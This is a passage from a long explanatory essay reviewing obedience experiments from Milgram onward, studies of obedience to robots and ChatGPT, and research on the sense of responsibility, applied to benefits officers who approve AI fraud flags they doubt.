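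Grzyb and Dolinski disagree for two reasons. First, a polite request from an authority can work as a command, as most employees know. Second, the fourth prod told people they had no choice after the experimenter had promised they could leave whenever they liked, and that contradiction was enough to make anyone rebel. The second reason fits the modern replications better than the original experiment, because Milgram's 1963 paper records a promise that participants could keep the money whatever happened, but no explicit promise that they could leave.

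The critics' argument has a simpler problem. The experimenter used the fourth prod only on people who had just refused three times, and they were the participants most likely to refuse any instruction. Similarly, a drug given only to patients who didn't respond to three others will show poor results, even if it is the best of the four. To compare orders with requests fairly, an experimenter would have to give some people the order first.

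Haslam and colleagues note that recordings show Milgram's experimenter often going beyond the four scripted prods. Gibson's *'The last possible resort'* examines a prod that later accounts had forgotten. Participants' responses to the fourth prod are good evidence against the idea that people do whatever they are told firmly enough. The theory of the agentic state does not depend on that idea, so this evidence does not refute it, but the theory has little direct support.

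### Did they believe in the experiment?

According to the main rival theory, engaged followership, people obey because they identify with an authority's cause, which in Milgram's experiments was science. Birney (2022), in *Engaged followership and toxic science*, stresses that participants were aware of the learner's plight even as they kept shocking him. On this view, they continued because they thought the research was worth it.

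Supporters of the theory asked social psychologists and students to read descriptions of 15 of Milgram's versions and judge how much a participant in each would identify with the experimenter and with the learner. Obedience was higher in the versions where the raters expected more identification with the experimenter. But these ratings are guesses by people who did not witness the experiments, and the social psychologists probably knew how Milgram's best-known versions had turned out. Grzyb and Dolinski add that the social psychologists expected participants in the most widely cited version to identify more with the learner than with the experimenter, yet that version had one of the highest rates of obedience.

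A 2014 experiment found that appeals to science persuaded people to continue with an unpleasant task, while orders did not. This supports engaged followership and fits the failure of the fourth prod. Grzyb and Dolinski object that the participants did the task online, harmed nobody and had no authority pressing them. In a recent experiment, they and their colleagues found that people were just as obedient when the researchers presented the study as a commercial marketing test as when they presented it as science. This seems to count against engaged followership, because people seem unlikely to give a stranger painful shocks out of devotion to market research.

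Participants' own explanations provide little support for the theory of engaged followership. The British Psychological Society's magazine The Psychologist describes work by Hollander and Turowetz, who listened to 91 interviews that Milgram's experimenter had secretly recorded straight after the sessions. Few participants talked about the value of science, and most doubted that anyone had been seriously harmed. Defenders of the theory reply that the interviewer was in effect asking people to justify bad behaviour, when they were unlikely to praise research. They add that many participants expressed trust in the experimenter, which may come from a sense of shared purpose. But someone can trust an experimenter, or a piece of software, without caring about the goals they serve. If the theory counts all such trust as followership, it becomes difficult to test.

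### Was it too awkward to refuse?

The third explanation is that participants wanted to stop, but stopping meant telling a stern man in a grey coat, to his face, that they would not do what they had agreed to do. Milgram saw this as an obstacle and wrote that participants were afraid of seeming "arrogant, untoward, and rude" if they broke off. In Deutsch and Gerard's terms, this is normative influence, which would leave a person's private judgement unchanged.

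Künstler tested the idea by sorting the versions of Milgram's experiment according to whether participants who wanted to stop had to confront the experimenter directly. Grzyb and Dolinski report that an average of 54.61% of participants went to the end in versions that required a confrontation, compared with 11.25% in those that didn't, a statistically significant difference.

This gap is striking, but the versions usually differed in more than whether participants could avoid a clash. Participants who chose the shock level themselves could stay at 15 volts without offending anybody, but they also had no instruction to go higher and so hardly any reason to. Every theory of obedience would predict a low figure there. The same is true of the version in which three teachers each proposed a level and the lowest counted. A participant could protect the learner just by naming a small number, and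 few went to the maximum even though both accomplices kept proposing higher levels.

The version in which the experimenter left the room is a cleaner test. The instructions, the machine and the learner's cries were the same as in the standard version, yet obedience fell from 62.5% to 22.5%. Fear of confrontation easily explains the drop. The agentic state can also explain it if an authority's influence weakens with distance. Engaged followership explains it less easily, because the research was just as valuable with the experimenter out of the room.

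Awkwardness can't fully explain the obedience, however. In two versions, the experimenter left and a second volunteer proposed the shock levels, so participants who objected had to contradict an ordinary person face to face. When the experimenter had put this volunteer in charge, 11 of 20 participants went to the end, compared with 4 of 20 when he had not. The groups were small, but the result suggests that people give weight to authority even when a boss has delegated it to someone else. An agency may be delegating authority in much the same way when it makes software the official source of its fraud flags.

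The effect of the refusing peers doesn't settle why participants obeyed, because the peers influenced them in two ways. Seeing two people defy the experimenter without anything terrible happening to them made refusing less embarrassing, and it also showed participants that two others thought it right to stop.

Künstler's own view is that participants were following rules. The experimenter had explained at the start that each wrong answer meant a shock 15 volts higher than the last, and participants accepted this arrangement by giving the first shock. Stopping later meant breaking a commitment, and the experimenter used the prods to tell them that he would not release them from it. Künstler describes this explanation as a research programme that still needs work. If it is right, a reviewer who agreed to a written procedure on taking the job could keep approving outputs because of that agreement,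 even when no boss is present.

Fear of confrontation seems the best supported of the three main explanations, largely because obedience fell when the experimenter left the room. It fits well with a weaker version of Milgram's theory, in which people feel less responsible without giving up responsibility altogether. Grzyb and Dolinski think that participants wanted to avoid both hurting the learner and disappointing the experimenter, and chose whichever felt less bad at the time.

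### Did they think the shocks were real?

All of this assumes that participants believed they were hurting someone. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2020) analysed an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant Taketo Murata, who had compared participants' belief that the shocks were real with the level of shock they gave. In 18 of the experiment's 23 versions, those who fully believed they were causing pain gave lower shocks on average than those who did not. In *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (PsyPost, 2019), Perry said that participants had made commonsense judgements about the situation and acted on them.

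Some of the obedience was therefore probably less sinister than it looked, but disbelief is unlikely to explain all of it. Milgram's 40 men rated the pain of the last few shocks they gave at 13.42 on average, on a scale that ended at 14. Some of them trembled and dug their fingernails into their flesh, which people who have seen through a trick don't usually do. Grzyb and Dolinski found no doubters among their Polish participants, who obeyed at a very high rate. Disbelief also doesn't explain why someone would stay and press the switches when he could have walked out, an objection that Künstler credits to Doris and colleagues.

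As in Asch's experiments, participants were questioned afterward, which makes their answers less reliable. A man who has just pressed the 450-volt switch on a stranger has a strong motive to say, and perhaps to believe, that he knew the shocks were harmless.

The interviews also mix two kinds of disbelief. Some people may have suspected that the machine was fake. Others may have thought that the shocks were real and painful but trusted the experimenter's assurance that they were safe. This second group is closer to a reviewer whom the AI has persuaded than to one who approves an output despite doubting it. Because of both groups, Milgram's 65% overstates how many people knowingly did what they thought was wrong, and there is no good way to estimate by how much.

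### An order to ruin someone's job application

A Dutch experiment avoids some of these difficulties. In *Administrative Obedience* (1986), Meeus and Raaijmakers replaced the electric shocks with a kind of harm that people can do from behind a desk. Participants met a man who had supposedly come to the laboratory to take a test that would decide whether he got a job. The experimenter ordered them, as part of a research project, to make the applicant nervous and disturb him during the test. He failed as a result and stayed unemployed.

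More than 90% of participants carried out the orders, a higher rate than in Milgram's comparable version. They complied even though they said the orders were unfair and they did not enjoy the task, which makes this study one of the closest matches in the classic obedience research to approving a recommendation despite doubting it.

Meeus and Raaijmakers also ran a version in which the experimenter was absent and another in which two peers rebelled. Both changes reduced obedience by about as much as they had in Milgram's experiments, where it fell from 62.5% to 22.5% without the experimenter and to 10% with the rebels. The Utrecht participants were more obedient to begin with, but much of their compliance disappeared when the experimenter was absent or their peers refused.

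The harm in Utrecht is much more like the harm from a bad AI output than Milgram's shocks were. When the benefits officer confirms a wrong flag, a claimant loses money through an ordinary procedure, much as the applicant lost a job through a test. Nobody screams or pounds on a wall, and the harm doesn't build up in steps until it is impossible to ignore, as it did on Milgram's machine. This kind of harm may be why obedience was higher in Utrecht, although the two experiments also differed in country, decade and task. The Utrecht cover story was also easier to believe, because people may suspect that a university would not electrocute a volunteer, but they know that applicants fail tests and lose jobs.

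A study of midwives by Martin and Bull (2008), summarised in Lumen Learning's *Group Behavior*, comes closer still to professional work. Junior midwives first answered a private questionnaire about good practice in delivering a baby. A more senior midwife then asked them to do something they had said they opposed, and most complied. The questionnaire shows that they disagreed beforehand, but not whether they still disagreed when they complied.

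Unlike AI reviewers, the Utrecht participants were instructed to do harm, and nobody had asked for their opinion. The benefits officer has formal authority to reject the flag and is there to use it, which should make refusing easier. Having nobody in the room giving orders should also help, if the officer reacts as Milgram's and Meeus and Raaijmakers' participants did when the experimenter left. But that effect may be weaker if a supervisor will see the override the next morning.

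## Do people obey a machine as they obey a person?

Milgram's experimenter was a man in a grey coat who gave his instructions in person. The benefits officer gets recommendations from software, which can't look disappointed or insist. Several research teams have tested how much this difference matters by replacing the experimenter with a machine.

### When a robot gives the orders

*Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) reports the closest copy of Milgram's procedure. Twenty people took instructions from a professor and another 20 from a humanoid robot. Both groups believed they were giving electric shocks to someone in the next room, and the procedure stopped at the tenth button, or 150 volts. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* reports that 18 of the 20 people in each group pressed all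 ten buttons. The two who refused the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth buttons, and the two who refused the robot both stopped at the eighth.

The experiment is good evidence that most people in this situation will do what a robot tells them, but much weaker evidence that they obey a robot as readily as a professor. Although the results matched, both groups were small. When 18 of 20 people obey, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%, and the true rates for the robot and the professor could still differ by about 20 percentage points in either direction.

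People obeyed a robot less than a person when the task was boring instead of cruel. In an experiment by Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025), reported in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, 75% of participants obeyed a human supervisor and 63% obeyed a robot. SWPS University's *When robot becomes boss* explains that participants had to change the extensions of computer files, and that the supervisor urged them on if they showed reluctance, for example by pausing for more than ten seconds. Those under the robot changed an average of 224 files, compared with 355 under the human, and took 82 seconds per file instead of 23.

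The timings exaggerate the difference. If people had spent more than three times as long on each file, they should have finished far fewer than 224, unless they also worked much longer. A few very slow participants probably raised the robot group's average. The gap in obedience doesn't contradict the shock experiment, because researchers would need about 230 people in each group to detect a 12-point difference reliably.

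Researchers at the University of Manitoba had used the file task earlier. Their account, *Can robots be managers, too?* (World Economic Forum, 2014), lists four prods, from "Please Continue. We need more data" to "The experiment requires that you continue". The sequence restarted whenever someone tried again to quit. The human experimenter was an actor in a lab coat. The robot was 58 centimetres tall and had a childlike voice, so people might have seen it as a toy and taken it less seriously.

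Later work makes that explanation less likely. *Please Continue, We Need More Data* reports that about half of participants kept going for a robot after saying they wanted to stop, and that the robot's form had no detectable effect. In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, most people continued for a robot, but they complied more with a human coach than with robots of any size or likeness to a human. Military cadets, who are used to a chain of command, complied with the robots no more than civilians did.

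People also seem more willing to resist a machine on moral matters. In *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors*, Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2023) report four experiments with 1,701 people. They consistently found that people followed unethical instructions less when the supervisor was an AI. They suggest this is partly because people see less of a mind in an AI supervisor.

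People are also more reluctant to take charitable advice from a machine than from a person. Xu, Zhao and Yu (2025), in *Employees adhere less to advice on moral behavior from artificial intelligence supervisors*, asked 1,642 people to imagine that a human or AI supervisor had advised them to do something charitable. In one experiment, detailed in an earlier version of the paper, *Ethical behavior recommendations proposed by AI supervisors* (2024), participants first said how many weekend hours a year they would volunteer. They then read an email recommending 416 hours, signed by either a Manager Wang or an algorithm called CSD300. On average, they moved 67% of the way towards the manager's recommendation and 34% of the way towards the algorithm's. That difference was only just statistically significant, but the other five experiments found a difference in the same direction.

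Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to people worrying less about an AI's opinion of them. Participants in this scenario learned that the algorithm would evaluate their performance every day, and they still followed it less. The explanation fits a remark by one of Venerina's participants that a crowd might judge you but an AI can't do anything to you.

### A costly rule from ChatGPT

Participants in these experiments had several possible reasons to comply, such as wanting to help the research. Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, used a task that removes most of these reasons. Each of 977 Americans saw 20 coins worth 10 cents each on a screen. One coin disappeared every second until the participant pressed a stop button, and the remaining coins were the participant's possible bonus. The screen also showed a minus sign that would turn into a plus at some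 point. The rule given in the instructions was to press the button only after the sign had changed.

The sign changed after 12 seconds, so following the rule cost at least $1.20 out of a possible $2. Breaking it carried no penalty and hurt nobody. Participants had to answer questions about the payoffs before starting, so they knew waiting would cost them money. They didn't know how much, because nobody told them when the sign would change.

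Suri and colleagues reason that people follow rules because of incentives, concern for others, respect for rules as such, or a sense of what others do and expect. In the coins task, the incentives favour breaking the rule and concern for others is irrelevant, so only respect for rules and social expectations can explain why anyone waits. Informational influence is also an unlikely explanation, because participants could see for themselves that stopping early paid more.

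Suri and colleagues told 487 participants that ChatGPT had chosen the rule and 490 that another user of Prolific, the website that recruited them, had chosen it. In the ChatGPT group, 64.3% followed the rule, compared with 63.9% in the other group. This is much better evidence of equal obedience than the two matching groups of 20 in the shock experiment. The researchers treated a difference of less than 6.7 percentage points as negligible, and the range of differences compatible with their data fell within that limit.

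However, the human in this comparison was an anonymous stranger with no authority over anyone. The experiment shows that people follow a rule from ChatGPT as readily as one from a stranger, but not that they would obey ChatGPT as they would a boss. In related work, Suri and colleagues found similar compliance whether the rule came from the experimenter, a political ally, a political opponent or a stranger. Who thought of the rule seems to matter little, perhaps because participants were deferring to the researchers, who put it in the instructions and would pay them at the end.

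People's attitudes to AI and their trust in it also did not explain whether they followed ChatGPT's rule. A reviewer might therefore follow a system they distrust, though people may respond differently to a recommendation than to a rule.

Other people's expectations mattered much more than whether the rule came from ChatGPT or a person. Suri and colleagues asked participants whether they would follow the rule if various shares of other people disapproved of breaking it, and made the answers count towards their pay. When at most a fifth disapproved, about 44% of participants said they would follow the rule. When more than four fifths disapproved, 74% said they would follow ChatGPT's rule and 80% said they would follow the person's.

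People who felt closer to whoever set the rule were also more likely to say they would follow it. Participants rated their closeness from 1 to 11 by adjusting the overlap between two circles, and averaged 3.9 for ChatGPT and 5.7 for a fellow Prolific user. When about half of others disapproved of breaking ChatGPT's rule, 70% of those who felt closer to ChatGPT said they would follow the rule, compared with 51% of those who felt more distant. The pattern was similar when a person set the rule.

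In the coins task, 66.8% of participants who felt closer to ChatGPT followed its rule, compared with 61.7% of those who felt more distant, a small difference that could easily be chance. Participants also rated their closeness after the task and weren't randomly assigned to feel close or distant, so these results can't show that making an AI feel closer would make people more likely to obey it.

### Who plays the experimenter?

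The robots and ChatGPT's rule told people what to do, whereas a fraud flag only marks a claim as suspicious, and the benefits officer can reject it with a click. If we apply the obedience experiments to AI review, the reviewer is clearly the teacher and the person affected is the learner, but the experimenter could be either the AI or the employer.

| In Milgram's laboratory | If the AI is the authority | If the employer is the authority |
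|---|---|---|
| Experimenter | AI system | Employer |
| Second volunteer whom the experimenter puts in charge | No equivalent | AI system |
| Teacher | Reviewer | Reviewer |
| Learner | Person affected | Person affected |
| Defying the experimenter to his face | Rejecting a recommendation on a screen | Departing from what the employer seems to expect |

Unlike the experimenter in Milgram's obedience studies, the AI doesn't prod the reviewer to continue, and a reviewer who rejects its output doesn't have to confront anyone. The fear of confrontation that helps to explain Milgram's results therefore has little effect here.

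Milgram's second volunteer is a closer match for the AI. More participants followed him to the end when the experimenter had put him in charge before leaving. Similarly, an employer chooses the software, builds it into the procedure and leaves the reviewer alone with it. Reviewers who approve a flag they doubt may be deferring to the employer that installed the system.

Software can be a convincing adviser, particularly when a client supplies it, without having much authority of its own. A Canadian experiment with 32 people offers some support. The University of Toronto's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive* describes how a Pepper robot helped participants with simple tasks, such as memorising a sequence of items. The robot was the experimenter for some participants and a human experimenter's assistant for others, and it was more persuasive as the assistant.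 The difference between giving advice and having authority may also explain why crowd-workers in Liel and Zalmanson's study followed an algorithm's wrong advice more than people's, while participants in Lanz and colleagues' study obeyed an AI boss less than a human one.

If all the authority came from the organisation, people would obey a robot as readily as a person. The shock experiment found no visible difference, but in the file task and the studies of moral instructions, people obeyed humans more than machines. The organisation seems to provide much of the authority, and a human supervisor seems to add some, perhaps because people care what a human thinks of them.

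### Obedience as a condition of membership

The sociologist Kühl (2009) gives a further reason to look at the employer. *Ordinary Organizations* argues that the obedience experiments accidentally recreated what it is like to belong to an organisation, so they are strong evidence of how people behave as employees but much weaker evidence of how people behave in general.

Milgram's participants couldn't decline one shock and carry on with the rest, because refusing to continue meant leaving the experiment. Kühl thinks organisations treat open refusal in a similar way. If a clerk in a student grants office won't hand a file to a superior, there will be a commotion, even if the file is unimportant, because the clerk has challenged the superior's right to give any instructions.

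Kühl adds that people find it harder to leave something they joined freely, because leaving discredits their decision to join. Pay seems to have been less important, since unpaid Yale students behaved much like Milgram's paid participants. New members also don't know exactly what they will have to do. They accept in advance that they will carry out a range of instructions without asking whether they agree with them. The management theorist Chester Barnard called this range the zone of indifference. Within it, an organisation doesn't need to persuade its members that an instruction makes sense. This would explain why Polish participants were as obedient in a supposed marketing test as in a scientific study.

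A 1930s experiment by the psychologist Jerome Frank illustrates the argument. He asked adults to eat 12 dry, tasteless crackers. Most people who heard that the experiment required it ate them without objecting. Frank told another group that it made no difference to the experiment whether they ate the crackers, but that the experimenter would try to make them do it. These people soon resisted, although the experimenter pushed them hard. People gave way when the task they had signed up for required it, but not when the only pressure came from the experimenter.

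Kühl also describes a planning game that resembles office work more than Milgram's experiment does. Participants played employees of a railway company who organised transports of foreign workers. They communicated only in writing and filled in forms for wagons and food rations. They could work out from their papers that these were forced deportations to a radioactively contaminated area. About 350 groups played, and only one resisted strongly enough to end the game. However, the organisers kept poor records, and the participants knew no real trains would run.

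People who won't refuse openly may still evade an instruction when nobody can check. In the version of Milgram's experiment where the experimenter gave orders by telephone, many participants told him they were giving the required shocks while giving weaker ones or none. Maj's participants may have done something similar when they stayed at the task but worked slowly for the robot. A reviewer might similarly evade the software by putting off a flag they doubt.

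Kühl calls these ideas ad hoc hypotheses that still need testing with new experiments. They also don't transfer neatly to AI review, because a reviewer can override the AI without resigning. On paper, rejecting bad flags is part of a benefits officer's job, so an officer who knowingly confirms one is failing at it. Membership can explain approval despite doubt only if reviewers believe the organisation wants something different from what its procedure requires. An officer might come to believe this after watching colleagues confirm nearly everything, or after hearing managers praise the software's accuracy.

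### What if the employer says that overrides are welcome?

An employer could test these explanations by telling reviewers openly that it welcomes overrides, while leaving the software exactly as it was.

If the AI is the authority, the announcement should change little. Reviewers would see the same recommendations, presented with the same confidence, and any discomfort at contradicting the AI would remain. To stop reviewers from approving recommendations they doubt, the employer would have to change the AI, for instance by having it present its recommendations as tentative.

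If the employer is the authority, approval despite doubt should fall sharply, even with the same AI, once the employer makes it clear that, in Kühl's terms, a reviewer can reject recommendations and remain a member in good standing. Frank's participants reacted in much the same way when they learned that eating the crackers wasn't necessary for the experiment.

Other explanations also predict a fall, so a fall would not show why the employer's wishes had mattered. Milgram's theory of the agentic state predicts one because the announcement would remind reviewers that the decision is theirs. Fear of confrontation would explain a fall if reviewers had been dreading a conversation with a supervisor, but not if they had always been able to override in private. The coins task suggests that a message from management might have little effect at first if everyone else kept confirming flags and seemed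 to disapprove of people who didn't.

The announcement should have little effect on reviewers who believe the AI or who never looked at the case. In the earlier invented example, reviewers approved 50 of 100 wrong recommendations but doubted the AI in only 8 of those cases. Even if it prevented all 8 of those approvals, the total would fall only to 42, and a manager looking at the log might conclude that the announcement had failed. To find out whether it worked, researchers would need to ask reviewers privately what they believed and compare them with a group that never heard the announcement.

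Research on refusing a human boss is mildly encouraging. Spector's *Supervisor Requests for Unethical Actions* describes a study in which employees felt able to refuse an unethical request when they knew that higher management would support them. But reviewers need more than an announcement to know they have that support. Those who have never seen anyone override the software may sensibly wait to see what happens to the first colleague who does.

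## Does an AI recommendation make reviewers feel less responsible?

A benefits officer may also confirm a flag they doubt because the decision doesn't feel like their own. The software raised the flag, the agency chose the software, and a claimant who loses money can appeal to someone else. An officer who thinks others are mostly responsible for the outcome has less reason to act on a doubt.

Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, describes two ways in which people stop feeling responsible for harm. They displace responsibility when they see their actions as stemming from an authority's instructions. They diffuse it when several people contribute to the harm, because each can attribute it mostly to the others. Diffusion can come from group decisions or from dividing work into small jobs that each look harmless. When work is divided this way, people stop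 asking whether it is right and concentrate on doing their own part efficiently.

An AI recommendation could lead reviewers to displace responsibility or to diffuse it. An officer who thinks "the system has decided" is displacing responsibility onto the software or the agency behind it. Another officer may accept that the decision is theirs but diffuse responsibility by assuming that the developers tested the software and that an appeals panel will catch any mistake. Reminding this second officer who has the final say would do little to help.

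Bandura also separates duty to one's superiors from accountability for the effects of one's actions. He thinks the most dependable functionaries have a strong sense of duty but feel little accountability for the effects of their work, because people who disowned all responsibility would stop working as soon as the boss left. A conscientious officer might clear every case by Friday, fill in every field, and still feel no responsibility for a claimant's unpaid rent. A survey that asked whether officers felt responsible for their work would miss this distinction.

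Displacing responsibility onto an authority is harder in an office than it was in Milgram's laboratory. Bandura writes that authorities in everyday life seldom accept responsibility openly and often avoid learning about the harm. According to The Psychologist, even Milgram's experimenter didn't say he was responsible unless a participant asked. Software can't accept responsibility at all, so when a reviewer displaces it onto an AI, no one has agreed to take it.

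### Measuring responsibility by judging time

People who have just harmed someone have a motive to deny responsibility, so some researchers use a measure that doesn't mention it. They use people's judgements of time to study the sense of agency, which is the feeling of having caused an action and its effects.

In a typical experiment, someone presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later, and estimates the time between the two. People tend to give shorter estimates when they pressed the key voluntarily than when their finger was moved for them. Researchers call this effect temporal or intentional binding. If a shorter estimate reflects a stronger sense of agency, anything that makes the interval seem longer has weakened that sense.

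*Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (Caspar, Christensen and colleagues, 2016) used this method to study people following orders. Participants worked in pairs and took turns as agent and victim, so they knew what they were doing to each other. The agent could press one key to harm the victim and earn some money, or another key to do neither. In one group the victim lost money, and in the other the victim received a painful electric shock, which was real, unlike the shocks in Milgram's experiments.

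In some trials the agents chose freely, and they chose harm in slightly more than half of these. In others, the experimenter stood next to them and told them which key to press. The agents estimated the gap between key press and tone at 437 milliseconds on average under orders and 370 milliseconds when choosing freely. This difference did not clearly depend on whether the order was to harm the victim or to leave them alone.

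A second experiment, with shocks only, found a similar difference in the time estimates. Recordings of brain activity also showed a weaker response to the tone when participants followed orders. This time, Caspar and colleagues asked participants afterwards how responsible they had felt. The average rating was 86.9% when they chose freely and 34.8% when they followed orders.

Both measures indicate that orders reduce people's sense of agency or responsibility, but they differ on how much remains. Participants' time estimates under orders were about the same as for passive movements, as if they had hardly acted at all. But they felt about twice as responsible when they obeyed as they did for the passive movements, for which they felt only 17.9% responsible. They didn't see themselves as mere instruments, which is how Milgram's theory of the agentic state would describe them. Their answers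 look more like those of Milgram's obedient participants, who also assigned themselves a large share of the responsibility.

People who feel less responsible under orders are also partly right, because someone who is told which key to press contributes less to the choice than someone who makes it alone. The benefits officer, who has a recommendation to consider and the power to reject it, is somewhere in between, and Caspar and colleagues did not test that situation.

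### Do time judgements measure agency?

Researchers still disagree about what the time estimates mean, as *Implicit and explicit sense of agency in individuals with obsessive-compulsive tendencies* (2025) acknowledges. *Intentional binding decreases during learning* (2025) reports that binding shrinks as people learn a task. People who perform better generally say that they feel more in control, so binding should grow with learning if it simply measured the sense of agency.

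Another possibility is that binding mostly reflects how predictable the outcome is. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (2026) found that participants' time estimates in a joint task were largely the same whether their partner was a human or a computer, and concluded that binding mainly depends on a stable link between action and outcome. However, when two humans worked together, those who took the lead reported more agency and showed stronger binding, so the measure seems to partly reflect how much influence people feel they have.

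Predictability is an unlikely explanation for the 2016 results, because the tones were equally predictable with and without orders. But the experimenter also stood beside the agents and watched them while giving orders, and looked elsewhere while they chose freely. Being watched from close by might affect how people judge intervals of a fraction of a second, regardless of its effect on their sense of agency.

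In a later experiment, the experimenter was not in the room. Caspar, Beyer and colleagues (2021), in *The obedient mind and the volitional brain*, analysed 25 people who gave mild shocks from inside a brain scanner and 25 who did so outside it. Those in the scanner watched the victim's hand on a video link and heard recorded instructions that they believed were live. They underestimated the gap before the tone by an average of 73 milliseconds when they chose freely and 74 when they followed orders, so orders had no average effect. Those outside the scanner underestimated it by 192 and 176 milliseconds respectively, a small difference in the expected direction.

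Felt responsibility, by contrast, fell by more than 60% in both groups. People who reported a larger fall also tended to show a larger change in binding, but the correlation was modest (0.38), so one measure can't substitute for the other.

Caspar and colleagues suggest that orders had less force in the scanner because the experimenter was elsewhere, as in the version of Milgram's experiment where he gave orders by telephone. That is plausible, but the groups differed in other ways too. For example, only the people outside the scanner had already been the victim. Any loss of force also didn't show in what people did. The 25 people in the scanner showed no average change in the time measure, yet they disobeyed an average of only 1.4 of their 48 instructions, although the researchers had excluded one person who systematically disobeyed for part of the session. The shocks were mild and the experiment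 wasn't designed to provoke refusals, so this is weak evidence about harder cases.

For studying reviewers, the direct question is probably the more useful measure despite its biases. It captures what people think they will have to live with, and the answers changed a great deal in both experiments.

### What happens when the authority is an AI?

Reviewers get advice from an AI rather than orders from a person. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2022 review, reports that many studies have found that automation weakens people's sense of agency. The most relevant study here is *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with military cadets.

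The cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of hurting bystanders. They worked without an AI in one block of trials, with an aggressive AI in another and with a cautious AI in a third. In the morally difficult cases, the AI's advice influenced their decisions. They also said they felt less responsible when working with either AI.

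The cadets felt less responsible with both the cautious AI and the one that favoured attacking, which suggests that having another party involved in the decision is enough. If they had only wanted an excuse for killing people, the effect should have appeared mainly with the AI that favoured attacking. But a cadet who holds fire may also need an excuse, because the enemies may escape.

The time measure moved the other way, but the two results conflict less than they seem to because they come from different comparisons. Salatino and colleagues found that implicit agency was higher in morally difficult situations than in others. Stated responsibility was lower when cadets worked with an AI than when they worked without one. A cadet could be more absorbed in a hard decision than in an easy one and still feel that an adviser shared the blame for it.

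In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), the AI restricted people's choices instead of advising them. The researchers asked 274 participants to watch ten videos of a delivery drone. In each video, the drone got into difficulty and participants had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. The screen listed six actions, but an AI system greyed out some that it classed as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants could select from six, four, two or one.

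In each of the first nine flights, one of the available actions was correct. On the tenth, every action led to a crash, even those that looked sensible. The participants then rated how much they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

People with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else. Whether people had two, four or six options made no significant difference to how responsible they felt. The benefits officer can either confirm or reject a flag, so this evidence suggests the officer would still feel responsible.

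But how responsible the overseers felt was a poor guide to how much control they had. Nobody could have prevented the last crash, so the people with one option, who felt less responsible, were closer to the truth than the people with six, who presumably thought they had picked the wrong one. Faas and colleagues see a risk that designers will add pseudo-choices, such as a second option that nobody should take, so that overseers keep accepting responsibility for outcomes they can't affect.

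People could always reject every available action, but they rarely did. The paper's counts for the four groups add up to 50 refusals in 2,800 decisions, while its discussion gives 44, and both figures are below 2%. Refusing couldn't save the drone, so the low rate is weak evidence about reviewers who can stop a bad decision by rejecting it. By the group counts, 22 of the refusals came from people with one option, more than from any other group, so the people who felt least responsible were, if anything, slightly more willing to refuse.

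It is also unclear whether people displaced the lost responsibility. If they had, they should have held the AI or its developer more responsible. Their ratings of the developer didn't differ between groups. For the AI, the abstract reports no change, but the results section reports a significant difference between the one-option and six-option groups. Perhaps the people with one option thought the crash was nobody's fault, which would be neither displacement nor diffusion.

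### Why did people accept more of the blame beside an AI?

Another set of experiments seems to point in the opposite direction. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) gave 1,801 people written scenarios about a two-member team that handled bank loans. The team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay, and the scenario didn't indicate which member was at fault. Some participants read about a human working with an AI system, and others about a human working with a colleague. All participants then divided responsibility between the two members on a scale from 0 to 100.

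Across four studies, the human received 7 to 14 more points when the other team member was an AI. This was true whether participants imagined themselves on the team or judged somebody else, and it was also true for a trivial filing error. The largest gap may be 13 points instead of 14, because the paper gives one group's average as 65.59 in a table but 64.59 in the text.

This result is surprising because people usually try to avoid blame, and an AI seems an easy target. Nyilasy and colleagues explain it by perceived autonomy. People think an AI works within limits that others have set, so they hold the human responsible as the one who could have done otherwise. In the study that measured perceived autonomy, it accounted statistically for about 5 of the 12 points by which the AI raised the human's share of responsibility. However, participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility,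 so some may have adjusted their autonomy ratings to fit. The effect wasn't explained by how much of a mind people saw in the AI or by how threatened they felt by it.

Timing may explain why these results differ from those of the cadets, who felt less responsible with an AI. Salatino and colleagues report how responsible the cadets felt while working with the AIs, whereas the bank scenarios measured responsibility after an audit had found a mistake. People may rely on an AI while deciding and accept responsibility once something goes wrong. But knowing that something has gone wrong isn't enough to make people accept the blame, since Faas's overseers gave their ratings just after a crash and the ones with a single option still disclaimed responsibility.

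The word "team" might also matter, because it prompts people to ask what each member could have done. Nyilasy and colleagues make this argument but did not test it, because all their scenarios described a team. A test would have needed a second group who read about the same loans and the same AI, described as a tool.

The comparison group is the simplest explanation, and it requires no conflict between the results at all.

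| Study | Groups or conditions compared | Human's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Salatino and colleagues | Working with an AI or without one | Lower with an AI |
| Faas and colleagues | One available action or several | Lower with one |
| Faas and colleagues | Two or four available actions or all six | No clear difference |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Working with an AI or with a colleague | Higher with an AI |

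When Nyilasy's participants imagined handling loans with an AI, they gave themselves an average of 48 to 59 points for responsibility, depending on the study, compared with 41 to 48 when they imagined working with a colleague. They never said how responsible they would feel working alone, but someone with nobody to share responsibility with would presumably be close to 100. So an AI reduces people's sense of responsibility less than a colleague does, but it may still reduce it a lot. Reviewers might feel more responsible if an agency replaces their human colleague with software, but less responsible if they used to work alone and are then given software.

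In both the bank studies and the drone study, people seem to have assigned responsibility according to how free someone was to choose differently. The AI in the bank seemed to have little freedom, so its human partner took more of the blame. In the drone study, overseers who had only one option took less blame because they had little freedom themselves.

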